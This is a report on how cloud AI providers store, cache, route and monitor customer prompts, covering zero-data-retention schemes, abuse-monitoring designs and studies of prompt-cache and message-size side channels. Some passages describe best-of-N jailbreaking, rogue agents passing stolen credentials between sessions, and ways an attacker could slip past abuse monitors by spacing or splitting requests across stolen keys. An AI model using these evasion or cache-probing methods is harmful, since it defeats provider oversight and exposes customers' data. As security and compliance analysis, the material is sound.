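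AWS's *Amazon Bedrock prompt caching* describes each cache as specific to one account, while Google limits each cache to one project. If an insurer ran its claims tool and a staff assistant in separate Google projects, they would have separate caches. If it ran both in a single AWS account, the documented limit would allow them to share a cache. Both limits should keep other companies out of the insurer's caches, although researchers have measured leaks through prompt caches on some services.

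How long cached data lasts depends on the provider and model. On Bedrock, many models have a five-minute limit, newer Claude models offer an optional one-hour limit, and GPT-5.6 models keep data for at least 30 minutes. According to AWS's *Prompt caching for faster model inference*, each successful use restarts the time limit, so instructions that the insurer sends all day could stay cached all day.

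Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* states that Google keeps cached data for up to 24 hours. The service uses memory first and, when memory is full, can write the computed numbers to disk for models that support this. Both kinds of caching are on by default for supported models.

### Stored conversations, files and agent sessions

Bedrock's Responses API keeps inputs and answers for 30 days when an application leaves conversation storage on, according to AWS's *Responses API*. Bedrock ties each conversation to a project, so an application in one project can't read or continue a conversation from another. A request for another account's conversation returns the same error as a request for one that never existed, so the requester can't learn whether the conversation exists.

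This separation works less well on bedrock-runtime, because its Responses API supports only the account's default project. Administrators there can grant permission to read conversations only for the whole project, not for individual conversations. A developer of the staff assistant who had that permission and knew a conversation's identifier could therefore retrieve a claim letter. The insurer could prevent this by using separate AWS accounts or by moving to bedrock-mantle, but moving would mean losing its invocation log.

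Microsoft stores conversations and uploaded files in the customer's own Foundry resource, and the customer can delete them at any time. A preview feature called stored completions also collects prompts and answers from live applications so that customers can use them to test or train models.

Batch jobs, which process many requests together when it suits the provider, also need stored files. Bedrock customers collect the results from their own storage in the region where they submitted the job. Microsoft keeps the files in the customer's chosen geography until it has spare capacity, then may process them anywhere it runs the model.

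Fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on a customer's examples, can leave traces of those examples in the new model. In *Amazon Bedrock security, privacy, and responsible AI*, AWS promises the customer a private copy of the model. Microsoft also reserves a fine-tuned model for the customer who made it and encrypts it in storage when it is not in use.

Tools create further copies of customers' data. Google's Deep Research agent, which runs long searches and writes reports, stores prompts and results for seven days. Customers can't turn this off, but they can delete a session early. CodeMender, an agent that finds and fixes software flaws, stores code during a scan. Google erases the code within seconds of the scan ending and deletes the rest of the record within seven days.

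### Keeping nothing on Google's platform

Suppose the insurer wants its tool to use a Gemini model without leaving any claim letters in Google's systems. Google Cloud lists settings the insurer would have to change and features it would have to avoid:

| What Google can store | Default | What the insurer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt caches, up to 24 hours | On for supported models | Turn caching off in each project |
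| Conversations in the Interactions API | On | Set `store` to false in every request |
| Invocation log | Off | Leave it off |
| Live API sessions, up to 24 hours | Off | Leave session resumption off |
| Queries to Google Search, up to 3 days | Stored whenever the feature runs | Use Web Grounding for Enterprise instead |
| Prompts and answers that use Google Maps, 30 days | Stored whenever the feature runs | Avoid the feature |
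| Snapshots of an agent's sandbox | Stored when the customer saves one | Avoid the sandbox API |
| Deep Research sessions, 7 days | Always stored | Avoid the agent |

The insurer also needs to deal with the prompt logs that Google may keep for abuse monitoring. Zero data retention may not be possible for some of Google's most advanced features.

To turn off caching, an administrator sends one request per project, which takes effect in every region. The administrator can then ask for the current setting, and Google's service returns this:

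```json
{
  "name": "projects/PROJECT_ID/cacheConfig",
  "disableCache": true
}
```

`PROJECT_ID` stands for the name of the insurer's project. `true` means that both the memory and disk caches are off. An insurer that objects only to the disk cache can turn off just that one and keep most of the speed.

The Interactions API is harder to manage because developers set storage separately for each request. If a developer forgets to set `store` to false, Google keeps the conversation, even if every other setting is correct. Bedrock lets an administrator block storage for a whole account. If the insurer sets its account's retention mode to `none`, Bedrock rejects any request to store a conversation, and an organisation-wide policy can stop anyone from choosing a different mode. AWS applies the account's mode separately in each region, so the insurer has to set it in every region where it uses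 Bedrock.

### Encryption keys

An insurer can make its stored data unreadable by withdrawing its own encryption key, but the key doesn't hide text from the service during processing, because the model needs the unencrypted prompt.

Support for customers' own encryption keys varies by service. AWS supports them for stored sessions on Bedrock, which hold conversation histories for applications built with open-source tools. On Claude Platform on AWS, a customer's key must come from AWS's key management service and be in the same account and region as the data. Google doesn't support customers' keys for the disk cache, so if the insurer withdrew its key, cached data from its prompts could remain readable to Google for up to a day.

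### Where requests run

Providers often send a request to another region to find a free machine. Bedrock customers can choose geographic routing, which stays within an area such as the EU, or global routing, which may use any of AWS's ordinary commercial regions. AWS advises customers with legal limits on where their data is processed to choose geographic routing, although global routing costs about 10% less. CloudTrail logs each request in the region where the customer made it and notes which region processed it.

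Cross-region routing can conflict with a company's existing rules, because many organisations block regions they don't use. If the insurer has blocked any of the regions in its chosen route, it has to allow them or the requests will fail.

AWS's guides also give conflicting accounts of where routed data is stored. *Geographic cross-Region inference* states that data is stored only in the region where the customer made the request, but AWS states elsewhere that a conversation routed through bedrock-runtime stays in the region that processed it. The guide to data retention says the same of content that AWS keeps for abuse checks. The insurer should assume that its conversations may be stored outside the region where it made the request.

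A European insurer that wants to use OpenAI's GPT models on Bedrock can't keep its requests in a single region through bedrock-runtime, because AWS lists only US and global routes for those models in its ordinary commercial regions. The insurer could use bedrock-mantle, which doesn't route requests between regions, if AWS offers the model there in Europe, but it would again give up the invocation log.

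Microsoft's "Global" deployments may process prompts anywhere the model is available, and its "DataZone" deployments in the EU may process them in any member state, but both keep stored data in the customer's geography. Customers using Claude in Foundry can choose global processing or processing only in the United States. On Google's platform, requests sent through the global endpoint can be processed in any region, and their cached data can be stored in any region.

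### Promises not to train on customers' data

AWS promises that it never uses Bedrock customers' data to train the underlying models. Google Cloud promises not to train or fine-tune models on customers' data without permission or instruction, and applies this to early releases as well as fully supported models. In 2024, Microsoft stated without exception that it didn't use customers' data to train its OpenAI service's underlying models, but its current promise makes an exception for customers who give permission or instructions.

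Customers have no practical way to test these promises from outside. They can choose contracts that include them and check that nobody on their staff has given permission.

### Confidential computing

Providers also promise to restrict their own staff's access to customers' data. When Microsoft's abuse monitoring flags content in the models it hosts, authorised employees can use secure workstations to retrieve individual records after a manager approves the request. This reduces the number of people who can see a claim letter, but the insurer depends on Microsoft to follow the procedure.

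Confidential computing aims to replace some of that trust with technical barriers. Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs describe the main parts in *Confidential Inference Paper*. The model runs in a trusted execution environment, a part of the computer that the hardware isolates from other software, including software that the machine's operator controls. In a process called attestation, the hardware produces a signed measurement of the program inside. A client can compare this measurement with the one it expects, and send its data or the key to decrypt it only if the two match.

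AI models usually run on accelerator chips separate from the main processor, so both need protection. Anthropic and Pattern Labs outline two ways to protect them. One uses accelerators with built-in confidential computing, and the other connects a protected environment on the main processor to an ordinary accelerator. The same methods can protect the developer's model from theft.

AWS uses related techniques in Mantle, the engine that runs models for both Bedrock endpoints. AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle* describes a system with no remote login tools, so AWS staff cannot sign in to the machines and read prompts. The system accepts only signed software updates and uses attestation to check the services that handle prompts and model files. AWS's service terms (AWS, 2026) also include its restrictions on staff access to the machines it rents out.

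Attestation can replace a provider's promise only if someone outside the provider can check it. AWS lets customers who run their own software on its rented machines do this, but doesn't describe a way for a Bedrock customer to check Mantle before sending a prompt. An insurer that wanted to do its own check could rent a machine and run an openly available model on it, but would then have to maintain the model too. Even a successful check only identifies the running software and doesn't prove that it is free of flaws.

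AWS also describes Mantle's design as "subject to" an exception for abuse detection, so its staff may read some prompts and answers for Claude Fable models.

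## Provider documents on abuse monitoring and data retention

AWS makes an exception for Claude Fable because of abuse monitoring, the provider's checks for forbidden uses such as fraud or cyberattacks. Customers can't turn these checks off themselves, but some can get an exemption. The checks work better if the provider keeps prompts and answers for a while, but many customers want a promise that it won't. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI took different positions on this conflict.

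### From classifier to suspension

A thief who stole the insurer's Foundry key could use it to send a GPT model a stream of jailbreak attempts, which are prompts written to get around a model's rules. Microsoft's July 2025 guide to monitoring its OpenAI models describes how the company would respond.

Models called classifiers first label harmful prompts and answers by type and severity. A second program then scores the customer's overall pattern of use. The score rises with the amount and severity of harmful content and with signs that the behaviour is deliberate, such as repeated jailbreak attempts. A single claim letter describing a stabbing would presumably score low.

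By default, another AI model then reviews a sample of the flagged text, and the monitoring system doesn't store the text that model reviews. A Microsoft employee may review a complex case if the model's confidence is too low. If the insurer's Foundry resource is in the European Economic Area, the employee is also located there.

If the review confirms enough abuse, Microsoft emails the customer, who can usually explain or fix the problem. Microsoft can suspend a customer who does neither, and may skip the warning if the abuse is severe or recurring. The email might be the insurer's first sign of the theft. AWS also relies on email, so the insurer could lose its claims tool if nobody reads the inbox.

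For most models on its platform, Google Cloud also checks traffic before storing any of it for abuse monitoring. It may log a customer's prompts only when a classifier finds something suspicious enough to investigate. For some of the most capable models, Google, AWS and Anthropic now store all the traffic first, so that software can search several days of it for patterns.

Providers treat apparent child sexual abuse material separately. If AWS detects it in an image, it may block the request, store and review the image, and report it to the authorities. OpenAI keeps such images for manual review even for customers with zero data retention, because US law requires the company to report them.

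### Filters that customers set

Bedrock Guardrails and Google's equivalent, Model Armor, also screen for harmful content, but they apply the customer's rules. The insurer could loosen its guardrail to let descriptions of injuries through, but it couldn't change what AWS counts as abuse. Guardrail results go to the insurer, whereas abuse monitoring results go to the provider.

Until AWS made central enforcement generally available in April 2026, a company had to check that each of its AWS accounts used the right guardrail. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails supports cross-account safeguards with centralized control and management*, an administrator can now apply one version of a guardrail to every account in the organisation, and individual accounts can't change it. The same filter would then apply to staff and to anyone using an account's stolen credentials.

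The administrator also decides how much of each prompt to check. The comprehensive setting checks everything, while the selective setting checks only the text that the calling program has tagged. The selective setting costs less, but the filter ignores any text that a developer forgets to tag. A wrong guardrail identifier can leave the filter unenforced or stop the accounts from using Bedrock's models.

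AWS says the policy covers every model call on Bedrock. However, the calls it suggests for testing the policy all belong to bedrock-runtime, and bedrock-mantle has no built-in guardrails. An insurer that uses both endpoints should test whether the policy applies to bedrock-mantle.

### What each provider keeps

The table compares the providers' current rules for keeping text to look for abuse. Microsoft's row describes its July 2025 guide, and Anthropic's comes from its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*.

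| Provider and models | What it stores | How long | Who can review it | Who is exempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock: OpenAI models, except the gpt-oss family | Traffic that a classifier flags | Up to 30 days | Automated systems | Eligible customers who get zero data retention |
| Amazon Bedrock: Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 | All traffic | Up to 30 days | Automated systems; AWS staff, if flagged | Customers eligible for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, until 31 December 2026 |
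| Google: most models | Prompts under investigation | Up to 90 days | Google staff | Customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement |
| Google: "Google Frontier Models" | Prompts and answers | Up to 30 days | Automated systems; Google staff, if flagged and under the online terms | Master Agreement customers, from human review only |
| Google: "Advanced AI" from other developers | All traffic | Up to 30 days | Automated systems; Google staff, if flagged | Projects for which the developer approves zero data retention |
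| Microsoft: OpenAI models | Flagged text that needs human review | No period given | Other models, then Microsoft staff | Customers approved for modified abuse monitoring |
| OpenAI | Prompts and answers from most functions | Up to 30 days, or longer if needed for legal or safety reasons | Automated systems and OpenAI staff | Customers approved for modified abuse monitoring or zero data retention |
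| Anthropic: Mythos and Fable | All traffic | 30 days, or longer if flagged or legally required | Automated systems; approved Anthropic staff, if flagged | Eligible customers who get zero data retention |

On Google's platform, the exemption for most models depends on the customer's contract, not on how sensitive the data is. Google's staff could read the insurer's flagged claim letters if the insurer signed up under the online terms, but by default they couldn't if it had a Master Agreement, a separate contract with Google.

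Google's "Frontier Models" category currently contains one model, Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive). Google stores this model's logs inside the customer's own environment and turns them into "anonymized shingles". Shingles are usually short, overlapping pieces of text that software can compare to find repeated or similar prompts. Google considers this compatible with zero data retention for Master Agreement customers because its staff have no right to read the logs. The text still exists for up to 30 days. In all three of Google's categories, the customer's own encryption key does not protect the abuse logs.

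Logging rules for the same model can also differ by platform. OpenAI by default logs prompts and answers for up to 30 days when a customer buys one of its GPT Sol models directly. Bedrock stores only flagged traffic for OpenAI's GPT models, while Google puts Sol in its "Advanced AI" category and logs all traffic. A company can therefore infer little from legal approval of a model on one platform about using it on another.

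Google and Anthropic also describe data handling for Claude Fable 5 differently. Google says customers must allow it to share their data with Anthropic for abuse monitoring, while Anthropic says the retained data stays in Google's cloud. Both statements could be true if Anthropic examines the data there, but neither company says whether it does.

### Exceptions to zero data retention

A customer with zero data retention still leaves some data with the provider. OpenAI distinguishes abuse logs, which it keeps for its own checks, from application state, which is data a feature needs to work, such as an uploaded file. Zero data retention removes prompts and answers from the abuse logs for every function, but it removes application state only for some.

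The insurer's summarising tool would qualify for zero data retention, because the Responses API supports it and ignores any request to store a conversation. If the insurer rebuilt the tool on OpenAI's agents endpoint, OpenAI would keep the application state until the insurer deleted it, even with zero data retention turned on. OpenAI would also keep uploaded files and fine-tuning jobs until the insurer deleted them. Even with zero data retention, OpenAI may hold encrypted prompt cache data for up to 24 hours on the machines that run the model.

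Customers need OpenAI's approval for zero data retention. OpenAI also offers modified abuse monitoring, which keeps prompts and answers out of the abuse logs but still allows conversations to be stored. Approved customers do more of the work of policing their own users. A European insurer may need approval anyway, because OpenAI stores a project's data in the EU only for customers with zero data retention, modified abuse monitoring or one of two stricter alternatives.

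After written notice, OpenAI can replace zero retention with Private Retention or Safety Retention for an approved customer's use of particular models. Under Private Retention, OpenAI keeps the text in encrypted logs on its own systems and bars its staff from reading it unless the law requires them to. Under Safety Retention, which OpenAI reserves for investigating or preventing severe risks, it may keep text that its classifiers flag, and its staff may read it.

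Anthropic's arrangement has similar limits. It keeps the results of its safety classifiers and may store text to comply with the law or combat misuse. Anthropic has to enable zero data retention separately for Claude Code, its coding agent, and a customer's administrator can't do it from the settings.

### Misuse spread over many requests

A system that checks each request separately and keeps no record of it can miss an attack spread over many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, which Anthropic gives as an example, the attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one will work. Suppose each variation has a 1% chance of getting through, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of 300 succeeds is then 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The other 299 requests are the best evidence of what the attacker is doing, but a system that checks each request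 separately can't use them.

Some attacks consist only of requests that look harmless. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave an example reported in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software, then in a later conversation asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. Either question could come from a legitimate security researcher, but together they may point to a planned break-in.

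Stolen credentials cause the same difficulty, since a thief's individual requests can look like the customer's own. AI agents can also cause it, since they may work for hours across several sessions. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026), Anthropic documented an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which one agent gave attack tasks to others and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

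A provider could keep only a score for each request and discard the text. The scores would expose the best-of-N attacker, whose account would accumulate a long run of flags, but would help much less in Houze's example, where neither question would be flagged. To connect the two questions, the system has to store something about what each one meant. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, says in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that, in general, a system can't detect behaviour over time without retaining something over time.

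### Anthropic's 30-day rule

From 9 June 2026, Anthropic required 30 days' retention of all prompts and responses for Claude Mythos, Claude Fable and any later models it judged similarly capable. The rule applied on every platform that sold them. It affected only organisations with zero data retention, which had to turn retention on before using these models but could keep zero retention for others.

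By default, nobody at Anthropic can read the stored text. If the automated systems flag something, a small group of approved reviewers can read it, and a log they can't alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the text after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

In an August risk report that Axios quoted, Anthropic predicted that the retention rule would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention". The company saw a real risk to its business, especially if competitors didn't follow, but considered retention essential for detecting attacks that span many requests.

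Customers' objections were mostly about who would hold the text and who could read it. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* lists some of them. A company that lets another vendor store sensitive data has to notify its own customers, change contracts and meet internal rules on storage and auditing. An insurer, for example, might have to tell policyholders that Anthropic now held their medical histories. Some companies also work under rules that let only staff with the right training and clearance see privileged legal material or drug-safety reports, and an Anthropic reviewer wouldn't qualify. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports that Europe's data protection law and national rules on health and financial records add to the difficulty.

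Anthropic has a reasonable case for storing text, but a weaker one for storing it for 30 days. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) points out that the company argued for keeping data for "a meaningful period of time" without showing why that should be 30 days.

### Private Safety Processing

OpenAI agreed about the problem but proposed a different solution. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (19 August 2026) previews Private Safety Processing, a system that searches for patterns across related requests without letting OpenAI's staff read them.

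If the insurer used it, its prompts and answers would go into storage that the insurer controlled. OpenAI's automated systems would examine related requests together. If they found a likely attack, the insurer would get the full alert and OpenAI would get only its category and severity. OpenAI could act against the account based on that signal. The insurer could investigate using its own records and choose whether to send OpenAI any text, perhaps to appeal. OpenAI also planned a version that stores the text on its own systems, encrypted with a key that the customer controls.

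Rollout began in September, according to iXBT's *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026). OpenAI's current data guide describes Private Safety Processing as an option within zero data retention and refers to a technical white paper on the system. Customers have to set up their own storage and meet other technical requirements. Private Retention, which OpenAI can impose on a customer, uses the same automated processing, but OpenAI holds the text. It supports only three OpenAI endpoints, including the Responses API.

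OpenAI contrasted the system with providers that require customers to hand over sensitive text, but the contrast applied only to customers who qualified for zero data retention. OpenAI keeps abuse logs for up to 30 days for ordinary API customers, including those who use older models.

### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic was already working on something similar. The day after OpenAI's preview, Anthropic's Sholto Douglas posted that the two companies had reached "the same conclusion - and the same solution", The Stack reported. On 1 September Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it had designed with more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators class as globally important.

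The system lets customers choose storage in their own cloud account, encryption under their own keys, and fully automated review. Customers who adopt these options keep 30 days of prompts and answers in a service such as Amazon S3. Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, reported that Anthropic's software, run by the cloud service, then scans the stored text in occasional 15-minute sessions. It looks for stolen credentials and signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberweapons.

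When the software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a Safety Case, a report that contains no prompts or answers. The customer's security team can load the case into its usual monitoring tools and then examine the stored text. Metz reported that Anthropic also gets an alert but can't open the related data.

Anthropic released the system as a public beta on 23 November. Help Net Security reported that it was available through Anthropic's own platform, Claude Platform on AWS, Bedrock and Google Cloud. Support for Foundry was still to come. On Bedrock and Google's platform, the cloud company runs the safeguards, so the text never leaves its environment. Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but customers pay their cloud provider for the storage.

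Anthropic promised eligible customers zero data retention for Fable 5 and 5.1 until the system was ready. On Bedrock, that interim arrangement ends on 31 December 2026, after which AWS will keep all their Fable traffic for up to 30 days. AWS's guide still describes customer-owned storage and keys as planned features, although Help Net Security reported that the beta covered Bedrock. An insurer that relies on the interim arrangement needs to ask AWS whether it can move its storage before the deadline.

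"Zero data retention" has therefore changed meaning. It used to mean that the provider checked the text and discarded it. Under both new systems somebody still stores the text, and with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards the insurer must keep 30 days of claim letters. That store would carry the same risk as an invocation log and be just as useful after a break-in.

### Untested parts of both systems

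Neither company's announcement gave a detection rate or a false alarm rate, so customers can't tell how much protection the scanning provides. Microsoft warns customers who opt out of human review that its detection may become less accurate. Anthropic acknowledges that people still help to confirm real misuse and dismiss false alarms. Under the new systems, customers take over that work. A large bank has analysts who can do it at night and at weekends, but a small insurer may not.

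Gogia thought that zero data retention shifts the burden of investigation but does not remove it. In August he said that OpenAI wanted to keep the alert and leave the case with the customer, while Anthropic wanted enough text to investigate for itself. With Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, Anthropic accepted much the same division as OpenAI.

That division works best when the customer is the victim, as in credential theft. If the customer's own staff are responsible for the misuse, the people who hold the text have a reason not to look at it or share it, and the provider has to decide whether to suspend the account based on a label such as "cyber, severe". The customer can appeal a mistaken alert by sharing the text, but it adopted the system to avoid doing that. After OpenAI's preview, The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted that the company had explained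 little about false positives.

Anthropic hasn't published the length of the window that its software analyses. Help Net Security observed that this matters for working out what an attacker could hide by spacing requests out. Attackers can also spread their work across victims. Anthropic originally justified storing text partly by the need to compare activity across accounts, but each customer's text now sits in separate storage under its own encryption key. If a thief split an attack evenly across API keys stolen from five companies, each store would hold a fifth of the evidence. Anthropic could compare the alerts from all five, provided that each fifth looked suspicious enough to trigger one. Neither company's announcement explains how its software connects activity across customers.

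Customers also have to trust that the provider's staff can't read the text. Encryption doesn't guarantee this, because the scanning software, like the model, needs readable text. Staff could still read it if they were able to change that software or copy its memory. In the conference talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Tetali argues that confidential computing and remote attestation can provide technical guarantees against such access while supporting strong safety checks.

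Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*, reported that OpenAI's Private Inference processes prompts inside isolated hardware, where in theory even the company's engineers can't see them. Private Safety Processing would run alongside it to look for abuse. OpenAI began testing Private Inference with a small group of customers in November 2026 and hasn't given a date for general availability.

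## Experiments on shared servers and model APIs

Providers promise that customers can't see each other's text. Researchers can test part of that promise with ordinary accounts by measuring response times and message sizes and reading the usage figures returned with each answer. Anyone can repeat such a test, which makes it stronger evidence than a provider's guide. Each result holds only for the models and dates tested.

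### How a prompt cache changes response times

A model must process the whole prompt before it generates the first word of its answer. When a new prompt begins with the same tokens as an earlier one, a prompt cache lets the model skip part of that processing, so the answer starts sooner.

The cache matches prompts from the first token up to the first difference. Suppose the insurer's tool puts the same 2,000 tokens of instructions before every claim letter. On the second request, the server reuses its work on the instructions and computes only the new letter. If the tool put the claim number first, the prompts would differ almost at once and the cache would save nothing.

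If several customers share a cache, one of them can tell from a fast response that somebody else recently sent a prompt with the same beginning. A competitor with a leaked copy of the insurer's instructions could send them and learn from the response time whether anyone was using them, but not who. Security researchers call this a side channel, a leak through timing or message size rather than through the answer itself.

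### The 2024 audit

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers in September and early October 2024, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Bedrock, Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service and Google. To check whether customers shared a cache, they used two unrelated accounts and collected two sets of response times. For the first set, one account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, and the other then sent a prompt with the same first 95% and a different ending. For the second set, they sent new random prompts that could not already be cached. They limited every answer to one token so that the response time mostly reflected how long the prompt took to process.

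If the two accounts don't share a cache, the two sets differ only by chance. Gu and colleagues checked this with a one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. It finds the moment at which the share of responses that have already arrived is furthest ahead in the first set. These response times are invented to show how it works:

| Set | Invented response times (milliseconds) |
|---|---|
| Same beginning as the other account's prompt | 210, 220, 230, 250, 400 |
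| Fresh random prompt | 300, 320, 350, 380, 410 |

After 250 milliseconds, four of the five responses in the first set have arrived and none of the five in the second. This gap of 0.8 is the largest at any moment. The slow response in the first set might have reached a server that didn't hold the other account's prompt. If caching made no difference, all 252 ways of dividing these ten times into two groups of five would be equally likely, and 10 of them give a gap of at least 0.8. The p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large arising by chance, is therefore 10/252, or about 4%.

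Gu and colleagues wanted much stronger evidence before accusing a provider. They collected 250 timing measurements for each set and required a p-value below 10⁻⁸, with a lower threshold when they ran several tests on one service. With that many measurements, a gap of about 0.27 meets the basic threshold. The strict threshold makes a false accusation very unlikely, but the test can miss a real cache if the signal is weak. On the chat models, the most expensive version of the test cost less than $10.

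The audit detected caching at 8 of the 17 providers. At 7 of those, unrelated customers shared the cache: Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. Anthropic shared its cache only within an organisation, as its documents stated, and so did OpenAI for its chat model GPT-4o mini. At both OpenAI and Azure, the sharing between customers was in text-embedding-3-small, a model that turns text into lists of numbers for uses such as search, so the audit didn't find that either company exposed chat prompts.

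Failing to detect caching is weaker evidence than detecting it. DeepSeek had a cache and reported how many tokens each request took from it, but its response times didn't reveal the cache, so Gu and colleagues had to use the reported counts to confirm that customers didn't share cached prompts. They also detected no caching at Amazon Bedrock or Google. Both now offer prompt caches, which they document as limited to one account or project, but the 2024 results can't show whether those limits hold.

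Even where customers shared a cache, Gu and colleagues couldn't read an unknown prompt token by token. One wrong guess ends the match, and every guess enters the cache, so a repeated guess may look right just because the attacker sent it before. They thought a known template with a few blanks would be an easier target. The insurer's prompts have that form, with fixed instructions before each claim letter, but an attacker would need the exact instructions before guessing the letter.

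Gu and colleagues told the providers about their findings in October 2024 and gave them at least 60 days to respond. At least five made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations or documenting how widely the cache is shared. OpenAI fixed its embedding model before the study came out in February 2025.

### Retests and resellers

In *CacheProbe*, Fahey (2026) used the same approach on OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in November and December 2025. With direct calls to the providers, he found no cache sharing between accounts. This confirms that the leak found at Fireworks in the 2024 audit was gone. It doesn't confirm the same for OpenAI, because Fahey didn't test the embedding model. He tested GPT-4o mini, which Gu and colleagues had already found to keep accounts separate.

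Fahey then sent the same kinds of prompts through OpenRouter, a reseller that gives its customers access to many providers through one account. The leak came back:

| Provider | Direct calls | OpenRouter's own credentials | Customer's own provider key, through OpenRouter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groq | No sharing detected | Cached tokens in 100% of requests | No sharing detected |
| Fireworks | No sharing detected | Timing difference, p ≈ 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ | No sharing detected |
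| OpenAI | No sharing detected | Cached tokens in 4.8% of requests | No sharing detected |

A provider separates caches according to the credential it receives. Requests from OpenRouter's customers all use OpenRouter's credentials, so the provider treats the customers as one organisation and lets them share a cache. Fahey reported this to OpenRouter in November 2025. The company acknowledged the report and asked to see his code, but didn't respond after he gave it access.

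For Groq and OpenAI, the evidence came from a field in the response that gives the number of tokens read from the cache. Customers want this figure because cached tokens cost less, but an attacker can also use it instead of timing responses.

Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *KeyPooling*, built a simpler test on the same figure. One customer, Alice, sends a long random prompt. Another, Bob, sends the same prompt, then Alice repeats it, and finally Bob sends an unrelated one. Through five open-source gateways, which are programs that companies run to pass requests on to providers, OpenAI reported these cached token counts:

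0, 1408, 1408, 0

The first zero means nobody had sent the prompt before. Bob's 1,408 means he read from the cache Alice had filled. Alice's repeat confirms that the cache was still working, and the last zero rules out the possibility that the service reports cached tokens for every prompt. With separate caches, the counts would have been 0, 0, 1408, 0. By default, none of the five gateways chose a provider credential based on which customer was calling. When two customers shared a credential, all five leaked with both OpenAI and Anthropic.

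Sun and colleagues also tested OpenRouter, which reports 10 million users. They identified 28 eligible closed models among its busiest in the last week of July 2026. Customers could read each other's cache on 12 of these models, which carried about a third of the traffic to the 28. One model showed no cache sharing, 11 gave inconclusive results, and 4 were not tested. The leak was therefore still widespread eight months after Fahey's first report.

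On one reseller's live service, the researchers also recovered eight consecutive words that they had planted in a second account's prompt. This took 258 requests because they had chosen each word from a list of only four. They calculated that the same method would need 98,370 requests if each position had 2,048 possible words, and rate limits or an expiring cache could stop it. Free text such as a claim letter is still hard to steal this way, but short fields with few possible values are more vulnerable.

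Resellers can't easily stop cache leaks between their customers on their own. OpenAI separates caches by organisation and doesn't sell extra organisations through self-service. Anthropic's own API separates them by workspace and allows 100 workspaces per organisation, so a reseller with thousands of customers has to let some of them share a cache. Sun and colleagues propose that providers accept a label for each end customer and enforce it on every cache read and write, but none of the providers measured offered this. A reseller's customer, such as an insurer, can avoid the leak by calling the provider directly or giving the reseller its own provider key.

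### Message sizes in encrypted traffic

Prompt caches can leak information about one customer's prompts to another customer. Streamed answers can leak information to anyone who can watch the network, such as an internet provider or someone on the same Wi-Fi. Encryption hides a message's contents but not its length. Many services stream an answer one token at a time, so the size of each encrypted message reveals the length of one token.

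Suppose a service adds 100 bytes to every token and sends the answer "The claim is valid". If each word is one token and includes the space before it, the messages are 103, 106, 103 and 106 bytes long. An observer subtracts 100 from each to get the token lengths 3, 6, 3 and 6. The answer "The claim is false" would produce the same lengths.

Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024), in *What Was Your Prompt?*, trained language models to turn such sequences back into likely sentences. One model guessed the opening sentence, and another guessed each later sentence using the earlier guess as context. The two models accurately reconstructed 29% of an assistant's responses and inferred the topic of 55%. The researchers judged success by similarity in meaning, and their standard was generous. One successful match was between a sentence about foods that help "mental focus and productivity" and one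 about weight loss and inflammation. The attack is better at revealing the topic of a conversation than what the assistant concluded.

The result is less alarming for a company that calls an API, for two reasons. OpenAI's API sent tokens in pairs, which cut the attack's success rate on opening sentences to about 18%, compared with 38% for ChatGPT in a browser when the service wasn't grouping tokens. The attack also relied on training with sample answers from an assistant like the target, because assistants tend to open their answers in predictable ways. When it was trained on ordinary web text instead, the success rate fell to about 5%.

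Recognising one topic is easier than reconstructing sentences. In *Whisper Leak*, a Microsoft study, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) trained classifiers to pick out questions about the legality of money laundering from 11,716 unrelated questions, using only message sizes and the time between messages. On 17 of 28 models, the best classifier scored above 98% on a scale where 100% is perfect and guessing gives about 50%. They estimated that if only one conversation in 10,000 were about the topic, an observer could pick out 5–20% of those conversations without a false alarm for 17 models. This figure extrapolates from a much smaller test on one topic, so it is only a rough indication of the risk.

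Cloudflare responded to the 2024 attack by adding random text to each message to disguise its length. OpenAI and Microsoft added similar padding after McDonald and Bar Or reported their findings, which they began doing in June 2025. That was more than a year after Weiss and colleagues had listed services from both companies as vulnerable. McDonald and Bar Or measured padding and two other fixes on GPT-4o mini:

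| Fix | Classifier score before | Score after | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | 97.5% | 92.9% | More data to send |
| Five tokens in each message | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in larger jumps |
| Decoy messages | 98.1% | 93.3% | Typically two to three times the traffic |

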